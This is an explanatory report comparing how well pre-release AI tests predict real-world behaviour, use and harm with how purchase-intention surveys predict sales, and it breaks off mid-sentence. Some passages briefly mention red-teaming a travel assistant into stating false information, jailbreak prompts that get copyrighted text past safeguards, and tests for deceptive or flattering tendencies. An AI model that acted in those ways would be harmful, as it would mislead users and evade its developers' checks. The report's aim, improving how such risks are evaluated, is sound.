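# How well pre-release tests of AI systems predict their real-world use, behavior and harm, compared with the record of purchase-intention surveys

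## What tests before release are meant to predict

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. A test can be a set of exam questions, an organized attempt to make the system misbehave, a study in which volunteers use it, or a simulation of the conversations it will have with customers. Developers must decide whether to release the system, hold it back, or add safeguards first. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the goal of such testing is to assess the risks of deployment to inform that decision. Developers want to know how the system will behave, what people will do with it, and what harm may follow once millions of people have access.

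A company about to sell a new product faces a similar question: how many people will buy it? A common way to find out is to ask them, and marketers call the answers purchase intentions. Morwitz (2014), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviewed sixty years of research on these intentions, which managers often use when making decisions about new and existing products. In one study, *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings*, consumers rated by mail how likely they were to buy a proposed product a few weeks before it went on sale, and their ratings were then compared with what they bought. Intentions correlate with later sales, but Morwitz describes the prediction as imperfect. Marketers can measure the error because they have data on both intentions and purchases. For an AI system, it is less clear which later measurement to compare with a test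 result, because the tests differ a good deal in what they measure.

### The main kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". SWE-Bench, a capability evaluation for coding, gives a model reports of real software bugs and checks whether its code fixes them. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers failed to bring it out.

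A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes a test item that offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. No answer is wrong, but the options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model that takes the certain $10 gives up $5 of expected money to avoid risk, while one that takes the 1% chance gives up $10 for a shot at the largest prize. The model's choices over many such items place it on a scale of risk aversion. Developers test for more worrying tendencies, such as deceiving or flattering the user, on the same principle.

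In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a pilot evaluation called ARIA. Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST told its red-teamers to get a travel assistant to state false information confidently, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu (NIST, 2025).

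In a user study, people use the system to do an ordinary task. In ARIA's version, which NIST calls field testing, volunteers planned a meal around their own dietary restrictions and then filled in a questionnaire. Some user studies measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift on dangerous tasks, because a malicious person working with a model may accomplish things that the model's answers alone would not suggest. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists uplift studies, benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and red-teaming as examples of the evaluations it requires.

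Finally, a developer can make a limited release, in which a small group uses the system for real work. OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, Codex, in this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 of these sessions to estimate how a newer model would behave in the same setting. However, OpenAI's staff presumably use Codex for different tasks than the public does.

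These methods can produce quite different scores for the same application. ARIA scored each application from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. A meal planner scored 6.3 when NIST ran a fixed script of prompts, 3.4 in red-teaming and 2.8 in field testing. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers showed the reverse order, scoring 2.3 on the script, 3.6 in red-teaming and 4.3 in field testing with ordinary users. The pilot was small, and the scores mix trained annotators' judgments with testers' opinions in different proportions, so they should not be read as failure rates. But the meal planner's lower score in field testing is easy to understand, because the volunteers were planning their own dinners, while the script had only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

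### Behavior, use and harm

A pre-release test may be meant to predict model behavior, human use or harm. Model behavior is what the system does in a given situation. Human use covers who uses the system, for what, how often, and what they do with the answer. Harm is the injury or loss that follows. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the system suggests a recipe containing nuts, the model's behavior has failed, but the recipe causes no injury until someone cooks and eats the meal. NIST apparently considered that step important, because its questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal and to use the application again, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Marketers collect the same kind of stated intentions.

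Safety engineers have long separated the parts of a risk. An international standard for safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, goes a step further. Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, explains that it treats the probability of harm as a product of two others: the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and the probability that the situation then leads to harm. For AI systems a division into three is more useful:

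**expected harm = Σ f(s) × m(s) × h(s)**

Here *s* is a situation, such as "a user asks whether two medicines are safe together". *f(s)* is how often the situation occurs, *m(s)* is the share of those occasions on which the model misbehaves, and *h(s)* is the average harm that results when it does. Σ means multiplying these three values for each situation and adding up the results. The values of *f* for all situations form the usage distribution.

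Suppose a developer tests an assistant on questions about combining medicines and finds that 2% of its answers are dangerously wrong. The developer expects 100,000 such questions a month, and doctors advise that about one wrong answer in a hundred will put someone in hospital. The forecast is therefore 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 20 hospital admissions a month. After release, the assistant proves popular with people who take several medicines, and it receives a million such questions a month. It still gets 2% of them wrong, so the test measured the error rate correctly, but there are 200 admissions a month, ten times the forecast. Admissions would also reach 200 if the developer had predicted the number of questions correctly but one wrong answer in ten put someone in hospital. If there were ten times as many questions as expected but each wrong answer were a tenth as likely to put someone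 in hospital, the two mistakes would cancel out and the forecast of 20 would be right by luck.

Real figures show a similar effect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and proposed a product of failure rate, prevalence and severity, much like the one above. Benchmarks measure only the failure rate. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 81% of the prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism, so it looks almost equally safe on both. But in WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT, sexual content made up about 5.9% of queries and violence and extremism only 0.8%. Multiplying each prevalence by the share of prompts that the model did not refuse gives about 1.15% of queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and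 extremism, a tenfold difference. The calculation assumes that the model complies with real requests as often as with the benchmark's prompts, and WildChat's volunteers may not resemble other users, so the ratio is more an illustration than an estimate.

Yu and colleagues also used a benchmark result to estimate legal liability in dollars. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of the benchmark's jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They imagined a platform with a thousand daily users and about 3.65 million queries a year, assumed that 1% of queries are jailbreaks and that about 0.2% of infringements reach a court, and used a typical award of $31,591. The expected liability is roughly $10,000 a year. With an unusually large award of $2.9 million, it is about a hundred times higher for the same benchmark score. They had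 no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they treated all jailbreaks as if they did, which is one reason they offer the result only as an order of magnitude.

The harm term can differ between users even when the model gives them the same answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and personal finance, and had another model judge their safety on a seven-point scale. The judge rated the answers at about 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it also had the profile of a highly vulnerable person, with some combination of low income, chronic illness or isolation. The researchers did not validate these ratings against human experts or track outcomes for real users. Still, a developer who estimates *h* for an imagined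 typical user will set it too low for some of the people who most need good advice.

A developer who considers only the intended uses of a system in effect assumes that people will never use it in any other way. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and they find that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### Stress tests and forecasts

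Many pre-release tests are not designed to estimate any of these frequencies. A stress test is used to find out whether a failure can happen and how much pressure it takes, whereas a forecast estimates how often the failure will happen in production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a released system handles. Williams and colleagues observe that developers' usual test suites serve both purposes, which makes the results easy to misread.

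OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations are stress tests built from real users' prompts that have already led a model to misbehave. A new model might misbehave on 30% of them and then, after release, in only one conversation out of ten thousand. That difference would not show that the test had failed, because the testers chose the prompts for their difficulty. A stress test fails when a serious problem of the kind it was designed to find appears after release and the testers never managed to provoke it. Capability evaluations are closer to stress tests in this respect, because a model's best effort is weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

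Stress test results become misleading when people read them as forecasts. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they examined rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail proportions, and that some benchmark developers call these proportions "probabilities" of unsafe behavior. Yu and colleagues recommend plainer terms such as "observed frequency", which do not suggest that the number applies outside the test.

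A stress test still has to concern something real. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that evaluation improved safety in other fields because it tracked real-world risks. In one of its examples, an American database of medical device incidents contained failures that depended on patients' race, and health officials used those records, collected after the devices' release, to write new guidelines on who should be represented in pre-clinical trials.

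### How to judge a forecast

Predictive validity is how closely a measurement taken now matches the outcome it is meant to forecast. Marketing researchers distinguish it from reliability, and *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* examines both. A measure is reliable if the same people give much the same answers when asked again. Reliability alone is not enough, because people could repeat their answers perfectly and still not buy anything.

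Calibration is agreement between forecast rates and observed rates. Suppose three models misbehave in 2%, 4% and 8% of test conversations, but in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of real ones. The test ranks the models correctly, which is valuable, but every rate is ten times too high. "Calibration" also means correcting the forecast rates, in this case by dividing them by ten. The correction will work for a fourth model only if its test rate is also ten times too high, and the only way to find out is to release the model and count how often it misbehaves.

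A forecast should also beat a naive baseline, which assumes that the next period or model will repeat the last observed rate. If the previous model misbehaved in 0.5% of conversations and the new one does the same, a test that predicted 0.6% came close but was less accurate than the baseline, which requires no test. Williams and colleagues included such a baseline when they tried to predict misbehavior by replaying past conversations with an unreleased model, and it was hard to beat.

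By these standards, the general verdict on AI testing is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The report gives three reasons, which affect different parts of the sum above. Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to, so even the figure for the model's behavior may be wrong. Risk in practice also depends on how different users interact with a system and on what follows, which a benchmark score leaves out. And testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail, so some situations are missing altogether. The report adds that tests often seem to overstate usefulness, but its definition of the gap does not specify whether they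 overstate or understate risk, or by how much.

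## How stated purchase intentions differ from actual purchases

Marketers usually measure purchase intentions by asking people how likely they are to buy a product within a certain number of months. The standard question, which Morwitz quotes, has five possible answers, from "definitely will buy" through "may or may not buy" to "definitely will not buy". In one study, between 70% and 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions.

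### From an answer to a forecast

To forecast sales, a company has to turn these answers into a number. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) describes two common methods. One counts everyone who gives a positive answer as a buyer, and the other assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and treats the average as the share of people who will buy. For example, "definitely will buy" might count as 1, "probably" as 0.75, "may or may not buy" as 0.5, and so on down to 0. If everyone in the sample answers "may or may not buy", the forecast is that half will buy, but someone with a 20% chance of buying could also give that answer.

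In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), the economist Juster proposed asking people directly for the probability that they would buy, because he suspected that a stated intention is a rough statement of probability. In July 1964 the US Census Bureau tested the idea on about 800 households that had answered its regular survey of buying intentions a few days earlier. Interviewers asked, for example, about the prospects that someone in the family would buy a car within six months. They gave each respondent a card with eleven answers, numbered 0 to 10, each with a phrase and odds. A 10 meant "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", a 7 meant "probable (7 in 10)", and a 0 meant "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)".

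In a pilot in a Detroit suburb, the midpoint of the scale was labeled "50-50", while the other points had only phrases such as "slightly better than even chance". Far more people chose the midpoint than the answers on either side of it. Juster thought that most respondents didn't find the phrases much help and defaulted to fifty-fifty, which interviewers sometimes suggested to people who hesitated. The cluster in the middle disappeared when every point had numerical odds.

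About 10% of the sample had answered "don't know" about their intentions in the regular survey, but all of them answered the probability question. Juster found that the probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying between households as the stated intentions did. Armstrong and colleagues cite later research, including two studies in New Zealand, that also found Juster's scale more accurate than other intention scales.

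### The size of the gap

Psychologists usually measure the link between intentions and behavior with a correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988), in *The Theory of Reasoned Action*, pooled results for 87 behaviors and found an average correlation of 0.53, which means intentions accounted for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in what people did. A later review of eating habits, *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, reports an average of 0.45.

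A correlation between intentions and purchases does not show whether as many people bought as said they would. If half of the people who said they would buy did so, and nobody else bought, the correlation would be fairly high, but the forecast would be twice the actual number of buyers. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) provides figures for both intentions and purchases, from 1980s surveys in which households stated their plans for buying a car or a personal computer and later reported what they had bought.

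| Purchase and period | Intended, first survey | Bought, first survey | Intended, a year later | Bought, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, within 12 months | 9.87% | 5.01% | 9.54% | 5.13% |
| Computer, within 6 months | 7.52% | 6.69% | 7.38% | 6.42% |
| Computer, in months 7 to 12 | 13.97% | 5.51% | 15.26% | 5.67% |

About half as many households bought a car as had intended to. For computers, the gap depended on how soon households planned to buy. The first survey found 89 purchases for every 100 intentions to buy within six months, but only 39 for every 100 intentions to buy in the six months after that. The ratios were almost the same a year later. A company that asked only about the next 12 months would have seen 21.5% of households say yes and 12.2% buy, without learning that plans for the second six months accounted for most of the difference.

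The close match for the first six months is partly a coincidence. In the later computer survey, 82 households planned to buy within six months and 72 bought in that time, but only 51 did both. Of the other 21 buyers, 11 had expected to buy later in the year and 10 had not expected to buy that year at all. These 21 purchases offset most of the 31 households that planned to buy within six months but didn't. Households that planned to buy within six months were still more likely to buy a computer during the year (59 of 82, or 72%) than those that planned to buy in months 7 to 12 (64 of 168, or 38%).

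All of these households had been surveyed, and asking people about a purchase can make them more likely to buy. The gap may therefore be wider among people who weren't surveyed.

### Why people do not do what they said

Sun and Morwitz attribute the gap between stated intentions and purchases to biased answers, changed circumstances and people not always doing what they intended. They built a statistical model that allows for all three, then removed each in turn to see how much worse the model fitted the data.

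Some answers are biased from the start because respondents exaggerate their interest in a product that seems desirable, or choose the first reasonable answer to get through the survey. Sun and Morwitz estimate that households had a 4.8% chance of overstating their intention to buy a car. For computers, they estimate a 3.9% chance that a household would falsely claim a plan to buy within six months, and a 13.3% chance that it would falsely claim a plan for months 7 to 12. This suggests that distant plans have a poor record partly because many were never real, and not only because of events during the year. Computers were new and fashionable at the time, which may be why people exaggerated more about them than about cars. Respondents with more education were less likely to overstate their plans for either product.

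Circumstances can also change after a sincere answer. A family that planned to buy a car may lose an income or face a large home repair, or the manufacturer may delay the model the family wanted. Sun and Morwitz could track only two such changes in the computer survey, a car purchase and a change in housing, such as from renting to owning. Either change made a household slightly less likely to buy a computer, presumably because it had less money left.

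Imperfect follow-through is the gap between intentions and purchases that remains when people answer honestly and nothing the researchers measured has changed. For example, the shop may be out of stock, or finding the right model may take more effort than the buyer expected. After allowing for the other two problems, Sun and Morwitz estimate a correlation between true intentions and purchases of 0.74 for cars and 0.54 for computers.

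Allowing for biased answers improved the model most for both products. For computers, changed circumstances came next and imperfect follow-through last. That order is tentative, because the data included only two kinds of change and left out prices and promotions. Sun and Morwitz assume that biased answers are always too high, and they do not claim that their model describes how people arrive at an answer.

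How accurately intentions predict purchases varies a good deal from one purchase to another. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) examined why. Sun and Morwitz report that the version of the study published in 2007 found a correlation of 0.76 between intentions and purchases for durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators. This is well above the average of 0.53 that Sheppard and colleagues found for behavior in general. According to Morwitz's review, accuracy also depends on, among other things, how researchers word the question, how much experience people have with the behavior, and how much time passes between the survey and the purchase.

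Stated intentions probably work well for durable goods because these purchases meet most of the conditions that Armstrong and colleagues list for a useful intention. The purchase should be important, and the buyer should have a plan, be able to carry it out, and be unlikely to change it because of new information before the forecast period ends. The survey respondent should also be the person who makes the decision, and should report the plan correctly. Candy bars don't meet the condition about having a plan, since hardly anyone plans to buy one next month, even though many people know that they probably will.

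### When intentions understate purchases

Purchases can also exceed stated intentions, although they fell short in all the household figures above. In Juster's main experiment, the average stated probability of buying a car within six months was 12%, but 17% of households bought one. This happened even though strikes in the car industry that autumn had left new cars in short supply, which should have reduced purchases. In the Detroit pilot, the average probability was 17% and the purchase rate was 22%.

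Surveys of intentions can also come out too low, because some people who do not intend to buy end up buying. Juster expresses the overall purchase rate as a weighted average:

**x = pr + (1 − p)s**

The share of people who buy is *x* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the share who intend to buy, *r* is the purchase rate among those intenders, and *s* is the purchase rate among everyone else. Suppose that 10% of people intend to buy a car and half of them do, while 7% of the other 90% also buy one. Intenders who buy make up 5% of the population (10% × 50%), and nonintenders who buy make up 6.3% (90% × 7%). In total, 11.3% of people buy a car, more than the 10% who said they would. If the other numbers stay the same, purchases exceed intentions whenever more than about 5.6% of nonintenders buy, because those buyers then outnumber the intenders who don't buy.

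Juster found that nonintenders made most of the purchases in the surveys available at the time because, although each was unlikely to buy, there were so many of them. They also accounted for most of the change in purchases from one period to another. In the example above, if the purchase rate among nonintenders rises from 7% to 8%, total purchases rise by 0.9 percentage points. The rate among intenders would have to rise from 50% to 59% to have the same effect. A forecaster could not predict the rise among nonintenders from the survey, since all of the new buyers would still have said no. Similarly, if an AI system has a very large number of users, a use that few of them plan can still become common if each has even a small chance of trying it.

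People can make these unplanned purchases without having lied or changed their minds. Someone whose old car has a 30% chance of breaking down this year can truthfully say they have no plan to replace it. If 100 people are in that position, about 30 will need another car. A yes-or-no question groups them with people who have no chance of buying, while a probability question separates the two groups. Juster attributes most of the probability scale's advantage to this separation, because the scale divided people who had said "no" or "don't know" into groups that later bought at quite different rates.

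However, intenders sometimes make most of the purchases. In the later of Sun and Morwitz's two car surveys, 42 of the 51 buyers had said they would buy, and only 1% of nonintenders bought a car. Intenders' share of purchases varies between studies partly because researchers define intenders differently. Counting everyone who says "maybe" as an intender raises the share. Juster also found that the share shrinks as the forecast period gets longer. The surveys may also have counted different purchases, since 17% of Juster's households bought a car in six months and only about 5% of Sun and Morwitz's did so in a year.

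*Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) gives a general condition for whether stated intentions will overstate or understate purchases. In Bemmaor's model, some people switch to a new intention after the survey. The average stated intention will be higher than the share of people who buy if intenders are more likely to switch than nonintenders, and lower if nonintenders are more likely to switch.

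A simplified version shows why. Suppose again that 10% of people intend to buy, and that anyone who reconsiders has a 10% chance of ending up with an intention to buy, whatever they said before. If half of each group reconsiders, 4.5% of the population drop their plan to buy (10% × 50% × 90%) and another 4.5% form one (90% × 50% × 10%). These changes cancel out, so 10% still buy. For purchases to reach the 11.3% in the earlier example, about 56% of intenders and 70% of nonintenders would have to reconsider. The survey's forecast is then too low because nonintenders are more likely to reconsider, even though they remain much less likely to buy (7% compared with 50%).

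Bemmaor also derived upper and lower limits for the share of people who will buy. Actual purchases fell within these limits except in predictable cases, such as new products.

### New kinds of product

Alexander's dissertation, *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (2008), examined how a product's newness affects people's plans to buy it. In 2004 he asked 2,692 members of an online panel which of 28 communication and entertainment technologies they owned, and which of the others they intended to acquire within six months. People who intended to acquire a product rated how certain they were of its benefits and how well they understood the trade-off between its benefits and costs. They also rated how much they would have to change their behavior to gain those benefits, and whether the product would let them do things they could not easily do already. Alexander combined these ratings into a newness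 score.

The score does not measure a product's age. Two-thirds of the panel already had a cell phone with text messaging, but people planning to get one rated it among the newest products on the list. Flat-screen televisions had the lowest score and blogging services the highest.

People were less likely to plan to acquire the newer products, and those who planned to were less likely to follow through. About four months later, 620 panel members reported the outcomes of 1,738 intentions. Alexander estimates that 28% to 37% of people who had intended to buy a flat-screen television had done so, compared with 13% to 19% for a blogging service. Both estimates are low partly because people still had about two months left to carry out their plans. But the difference suggests that applying a familiar product's conversion rate to a really new one would make the forecast too high.

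The difference also grew with time. One month after the survey, newness had no clear effect on whether people carried out their plans. After that, people who had not yet bought the product became more likely to buy it each month if it was among the least new, and less likely if it was among the newest.

The evidence for this widening is stronger than the evidence for the overall difference. In a stricter analysis, Alexander estimated a purchase rate for each product and then compared the products. Newness no longer had a statistically significant effect on overall follow-through unless he adjusted for price and for how many people already owned the product. The widening over time was significant with or without those adjustments.

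Alexander had expected newer products to do worse because people tend to think about benefits when a purchase is far off and about practical difficulties when it is close. Really new products offer large benefits but require large changes in behavior, so they should lose more of their appeal as the time to buy approaches. That does not explain why people became more likely to buy the less new products as the months passed. In a further study, business students had given less thought to where and when they would buy the newer products and came across less new information about them in the following days, which suggested other reasons why those products do worse.

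Buyers also predicted their use of a product less accurately the newer it was. Alexander and two colleagues found this in a related project, in which they asked people who were within a week of acquiring a new technology how they expected to use it at first. People who expected to use more features than the average person overestimated their use, and people who expected to use fewer underestimated it. Reducing every answer by the same percentage would improve the first group's forecasts but make the second group's worse. None of the technologies was an AI system, but developers ask for the same kind of forecast when they ask volunteers in a user study how they would use an unfamiliar assistant.

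## How marketers correct purchase intentions, and when the correction works

If half of the people who say they will buy a car go on to buy one, and this share stays about the same every year, a company can still forecast from its survey. It only has to count each "yes" as half a buyer. Marketers call this share a conversion rate, and they can estimate one for each possible answer, including the negative ones. The forecast is then:

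**expected share of buyers = Σ q(a) × c(a)**

Here *q(a)* is the share of respondents who choose answer *a*, and *c(a)* is the conversion rate for that answer. Suppose 10% of respondents say they will definitely buy, 20% say they probably will, 30% say they may or may not, and 40% give a negative answer. In the past, 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% of people who gave these answers bought. The forecast is that 10.9% of respondents will buy (5% + 4% + 1.5% + 0.4%). Counting everyone who answered "definitely" or "probably" as a buyer would put the forecast at 30%.

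A company that already sells the product can get its conversion rates by asking households from an earlier survey what they bought. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the rates for a new product can come from similar products or from industry norms. One norm, associated with the commercial forecasting system BASES, is that 75% of people who answer "definitely will buy" (the "top box") will buy. Using 75% instead of 50% in the example raises the forecast from 10.9% to 13.4%, so a company that borrows a norm needs some reason to think it fits its product.

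Calculating a separate rate for every answer uses more of the survey, but each rate depends on fewer people. In Sun and Morwitz's later car survey, 42 of the 95 households that intended to buy did so, or 44%. With so few households, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 54%, and splitting the 95 into smaller groups would make each group's rate even less certain. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Morwitz and Schmittlein in which two rates, one for all intenders and one for everyone else, produced better forecasts than a rate for each group.

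### Morrison's model

In 1979 the marketing researcher Morrison published a model of how stated intentions relate to purchases. It allows for three problems, as Armstrong and colleagues describe it. People's answers contain random error, their intentions can change after the survey, and the average answer can be too high or too low. In simplified form, the model has two steps:

**T = k × S + (1 − k) × M**

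**P = (1 − ρ) × T + ρ × M − b**

*S* is a person's stated chance of buying, and *M* is the average of *S* across the survey. *T* is the best estimate of the person's true intention, and *k*, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the answers. *P* is the person's actual chance of buying, *ρ* (rho) is the probability that the intention changes before the purchase, and *b* is the bias.

Suppose the average answer is 10%, *k* is 0.7, *ρ* is 0.4 and *b* is 2 percentage points. Someone who states an 80% chance of buying has an estimated true intention of 59% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%). The estimate is lower than the answer because weak intentions are much more common than strong ones, so a very high answer is more likely to be an overstatement than an understatement. Changes of mind and bias reduce the person's chance of buying to about 37%. By the same arithmetic, someone who states a 0% chance has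 about a 4% chance of buying.

Adjusting for random error and changes of mind lowers the forecast for the most eager respondents and raises it for the least eager. These adjustments cancel out across the whole sample, so the share of people who buy is the average answer minus the bias, or 8% in the example. At Bemmaor's suggestion, Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method that subtracts the last period's gap between intentions and purchases from the current average intention. Bemmaor's own model allows intenders and nonintenders to change their minds at different rates.

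In Morrison's model, purchases rise in a straight line with stated intentions. Kalwani and Silk checked this against several sets of data in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* (1982). A straight line fitted the data for durable goods. For branded packaged goods, such as a particular brand of coffee, a line with a bend fitted better, because an increase in stated intentions had little effect on purchases until the intentions passed a threshold. An advertisement that moved people from "definitely will not buy" to "probably will not buy" would then raise the average intention without selling much more coffee. Kalwani and Silk suspect that the biases in people's answers also have different causes for the two kinds of product, which is a reason not to apply a correction developed for cars to groceries.

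### A worked example

Sun and Morwitz surveyed car and computer buyers twice, about a year apart, so a simple correction based on the first survey can be tested on the second. In the first survey, 13.97% of households planned to buy a computer in months 7 to 12, and 5.51% bought one, a ratio of 0.394. In the second survey, 15.26% had the same plan. Multiplying 15.26% by 0.394 gives a forecast of 6.0%, and 5.67% bought one. The table shows the same calculation for all three types of purchase, along with a naive baseline that repeats the first survey's purchase rate.

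| Purchase, second survey | Intended | Corrected forecast | Earlier rate repeated | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, within 6 months | 7.38% | 6.6% | 6.69% | 6.42% |
| Computer, in months 7 to 12 | 15.26% | 6.0% | 5.51% | 5.67% |
| Car, within 12 months | 9.54% | 4.8% | 5.01% | 5.13% |

Correcting the intentions reduces their average error from 5 percentage points to about 0.3. But the naive baseline, which ignores the second survey, has an average error of about 0.2 and is more accurate in two of the three cases.

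This comparison was calculated for this report from Sun and Morwitz's percentages, and three cases are too few to prove much. In a sample of about 1,000 households, chance typically moves a purchase rate of this size by about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than any of the errors that remain after correction. The changes in stated intentions between the two surveys are also small enough to be chance, but the correction adjusts the forecast as if they were real. For cars, slightly fewer households said they intended to buy, so the correction lowered the forecast, but purchases rose.

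More elaborate models were not clearly better at predicting total purchases. Sun and Morwitz applied several to the second survey. For cars, the predictions from Morrison's model add up to 152 buyers, but only 51 households bought. Most of the error came from the 905 households that did not intend to buy. The model predicted that 114 of them (12.6%) would buy, and 9 did. For computers, it predicted a total of 138 buyers, very close to the actual 136, but only because it predicted too few purchases by households that intended to buy and too many by the rest.

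The fullest version of Sun and Morwitz's model predicted 53 car buyers and 140 computer buyers. Repeating the earlier purchase rates would have given 50 and 135, which is slightly closer for computers and at least as close for cars. However, the model also uses details such as income and occupation to predict which households will buy, which repeating the earlier rates cannot do. Among households that intended to buy a car, it correctly predicted whether 92% would buy, whereas assuming that none would buy would have been correct for 56%. A company deciding where to send brochures might therefore find the model useful even if it does not improve the sales forecast.

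### The dispute over past sales

Researchers have tested the naive baseline, which simply extends past sales, on longer records and reached opposite conclusions. *The accuracy of the Conference Board's buying plans index* (Schnaars, Lee and Elango, 1997) compared this baseline with forecasts based on the buying plans that the Conference Board, an American business research organization, collects from households. Over 177 months, the baseline predicted sales of durable goods more accurately, and the researchers found very little support for using buying intentions.

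Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse in four data sets, three on cars and one on wireless telephone service. They divided the average error of each forecast by the error from assuming no change since the last period. A score of 1 means the survey did not reduce the error, and 0.67 means it reduced the error by a third.

| Data | Number of forecasts | Separate rate for each answer | Last gap subtracted | Bemmaor's method | Combined forecast |
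|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1961–65 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars, 1978–87 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| US wireless, 2 months ahead | 24 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| US wireless, 12 months ahead | 4 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Every score is below 1, and the combined forecasts reduced the error by about a third on average. But some rows contain only three or four forecasts, and the baseline was already accurate. In France, where about 20% of the sample bought a car each year, a forecast of no change was off by only 0.66 percentage points on average. The combined forecast reduced that error to about 0.5 points.

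All of these methods also needed data on past purchases to calculate a conversion rate or a bias. The results therefore show that intentions can add information to past sales, but not that intentions can replace them.

The combined forecast is a plain average of the different intention methods. Averaging helps because the methods often make different mistakes. If one forecast is 2 points too high and another is 1 point too low, their average is half a point too high. Bemmaor's method alone did as well as the combined forecast or better in every case, but Armstrong and colleagues had no reason to expect that beforehand. A company that doesn't know which method will work best can average them.

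Armstrong and colleagues investigated why their results differed from those of Schnaars and his colleagues. They used their own approach on the Conference Board data, and the other team's approach on their own data. Past sales still did better with the Conference Board data, and intentions still did better with the other four data sets, so the data probably explain the difference.

Several features of the Conference Board's survey could explain this. Its question had only three answers (yes, no and maybe). The survey covered about 3,000 households a month, few of which would buy a car or a house within six months, so chance could have a large effect on the results. It also did not go back to the same households to ask what they had bought, so Armstrong and colleagues had to take sales figures from trade and government publications and could not calculate a conversion rate for each answer.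 They could only subtract the last gap between intentions and sales from the new intentions figure. This sometimes gave a negative forecast, which they replaced with zero. For example, if 10% of households intend to buy and 4% do, the gap is 6 points, and if only 5% intend to buy next time, the forecast is minus 1%.

Armstrong and colleagues' results may also have been too favorable. They asked the same people about their intentions and their purchases, and asking about intentions may have influenced what people bought. Intentions still did better than past sales when they compared the wireless forecasts with subscription data from other households and from a firm that tracked the whole market. This is good evidence for wireless service, but they had no such check for cars, and they recommended more research to settle the dispute.

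Simple baselines have also beaten more sophisticated methods in other areas of marketing. Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987), in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*, describe a test of six diffusion models, which predict how a product spreads through a population. For products such as dishwashers and color televisions, a straight-line trend missed by 18.5% on average, while the diffusion models missed by 43% to 81%. All the forecasts started from 1961, so an unusual year could have affected the comparison.

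A no-change baseline does well when sales are steady, but it always misses a sudden rise or fall. Armstrong and colleagues suggest giving intentions more weight when people expect large changes and know a good deal about what they will do. For example, if a new tax on cars takes effect in January, last year's sales don't reflect it, but households may already have decided to buy in December.

### Forecasting sales of new groceries

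A new product has no past sales to base a forecast on, so companies often sell it in a small area, called a test market, before a wider launch. Many packaged goods fail at this stage. Silk and Urban's *Pre-Test-Market Evaluation of New Packaged Goods* (1978) introduced a set of measurements and models, later known as ASSESSOR, to find these failures earlier. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain, ASSESSOR uses surveys, simulated shopping and managers' judgments in two models of the product's long-term market share. One model is based on people's preferences, and the other on how many people will try the product and buy it again.

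The idea behind a trial-and-repeat model is simple. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the probability that a household becomes a regular user as the product of three others:
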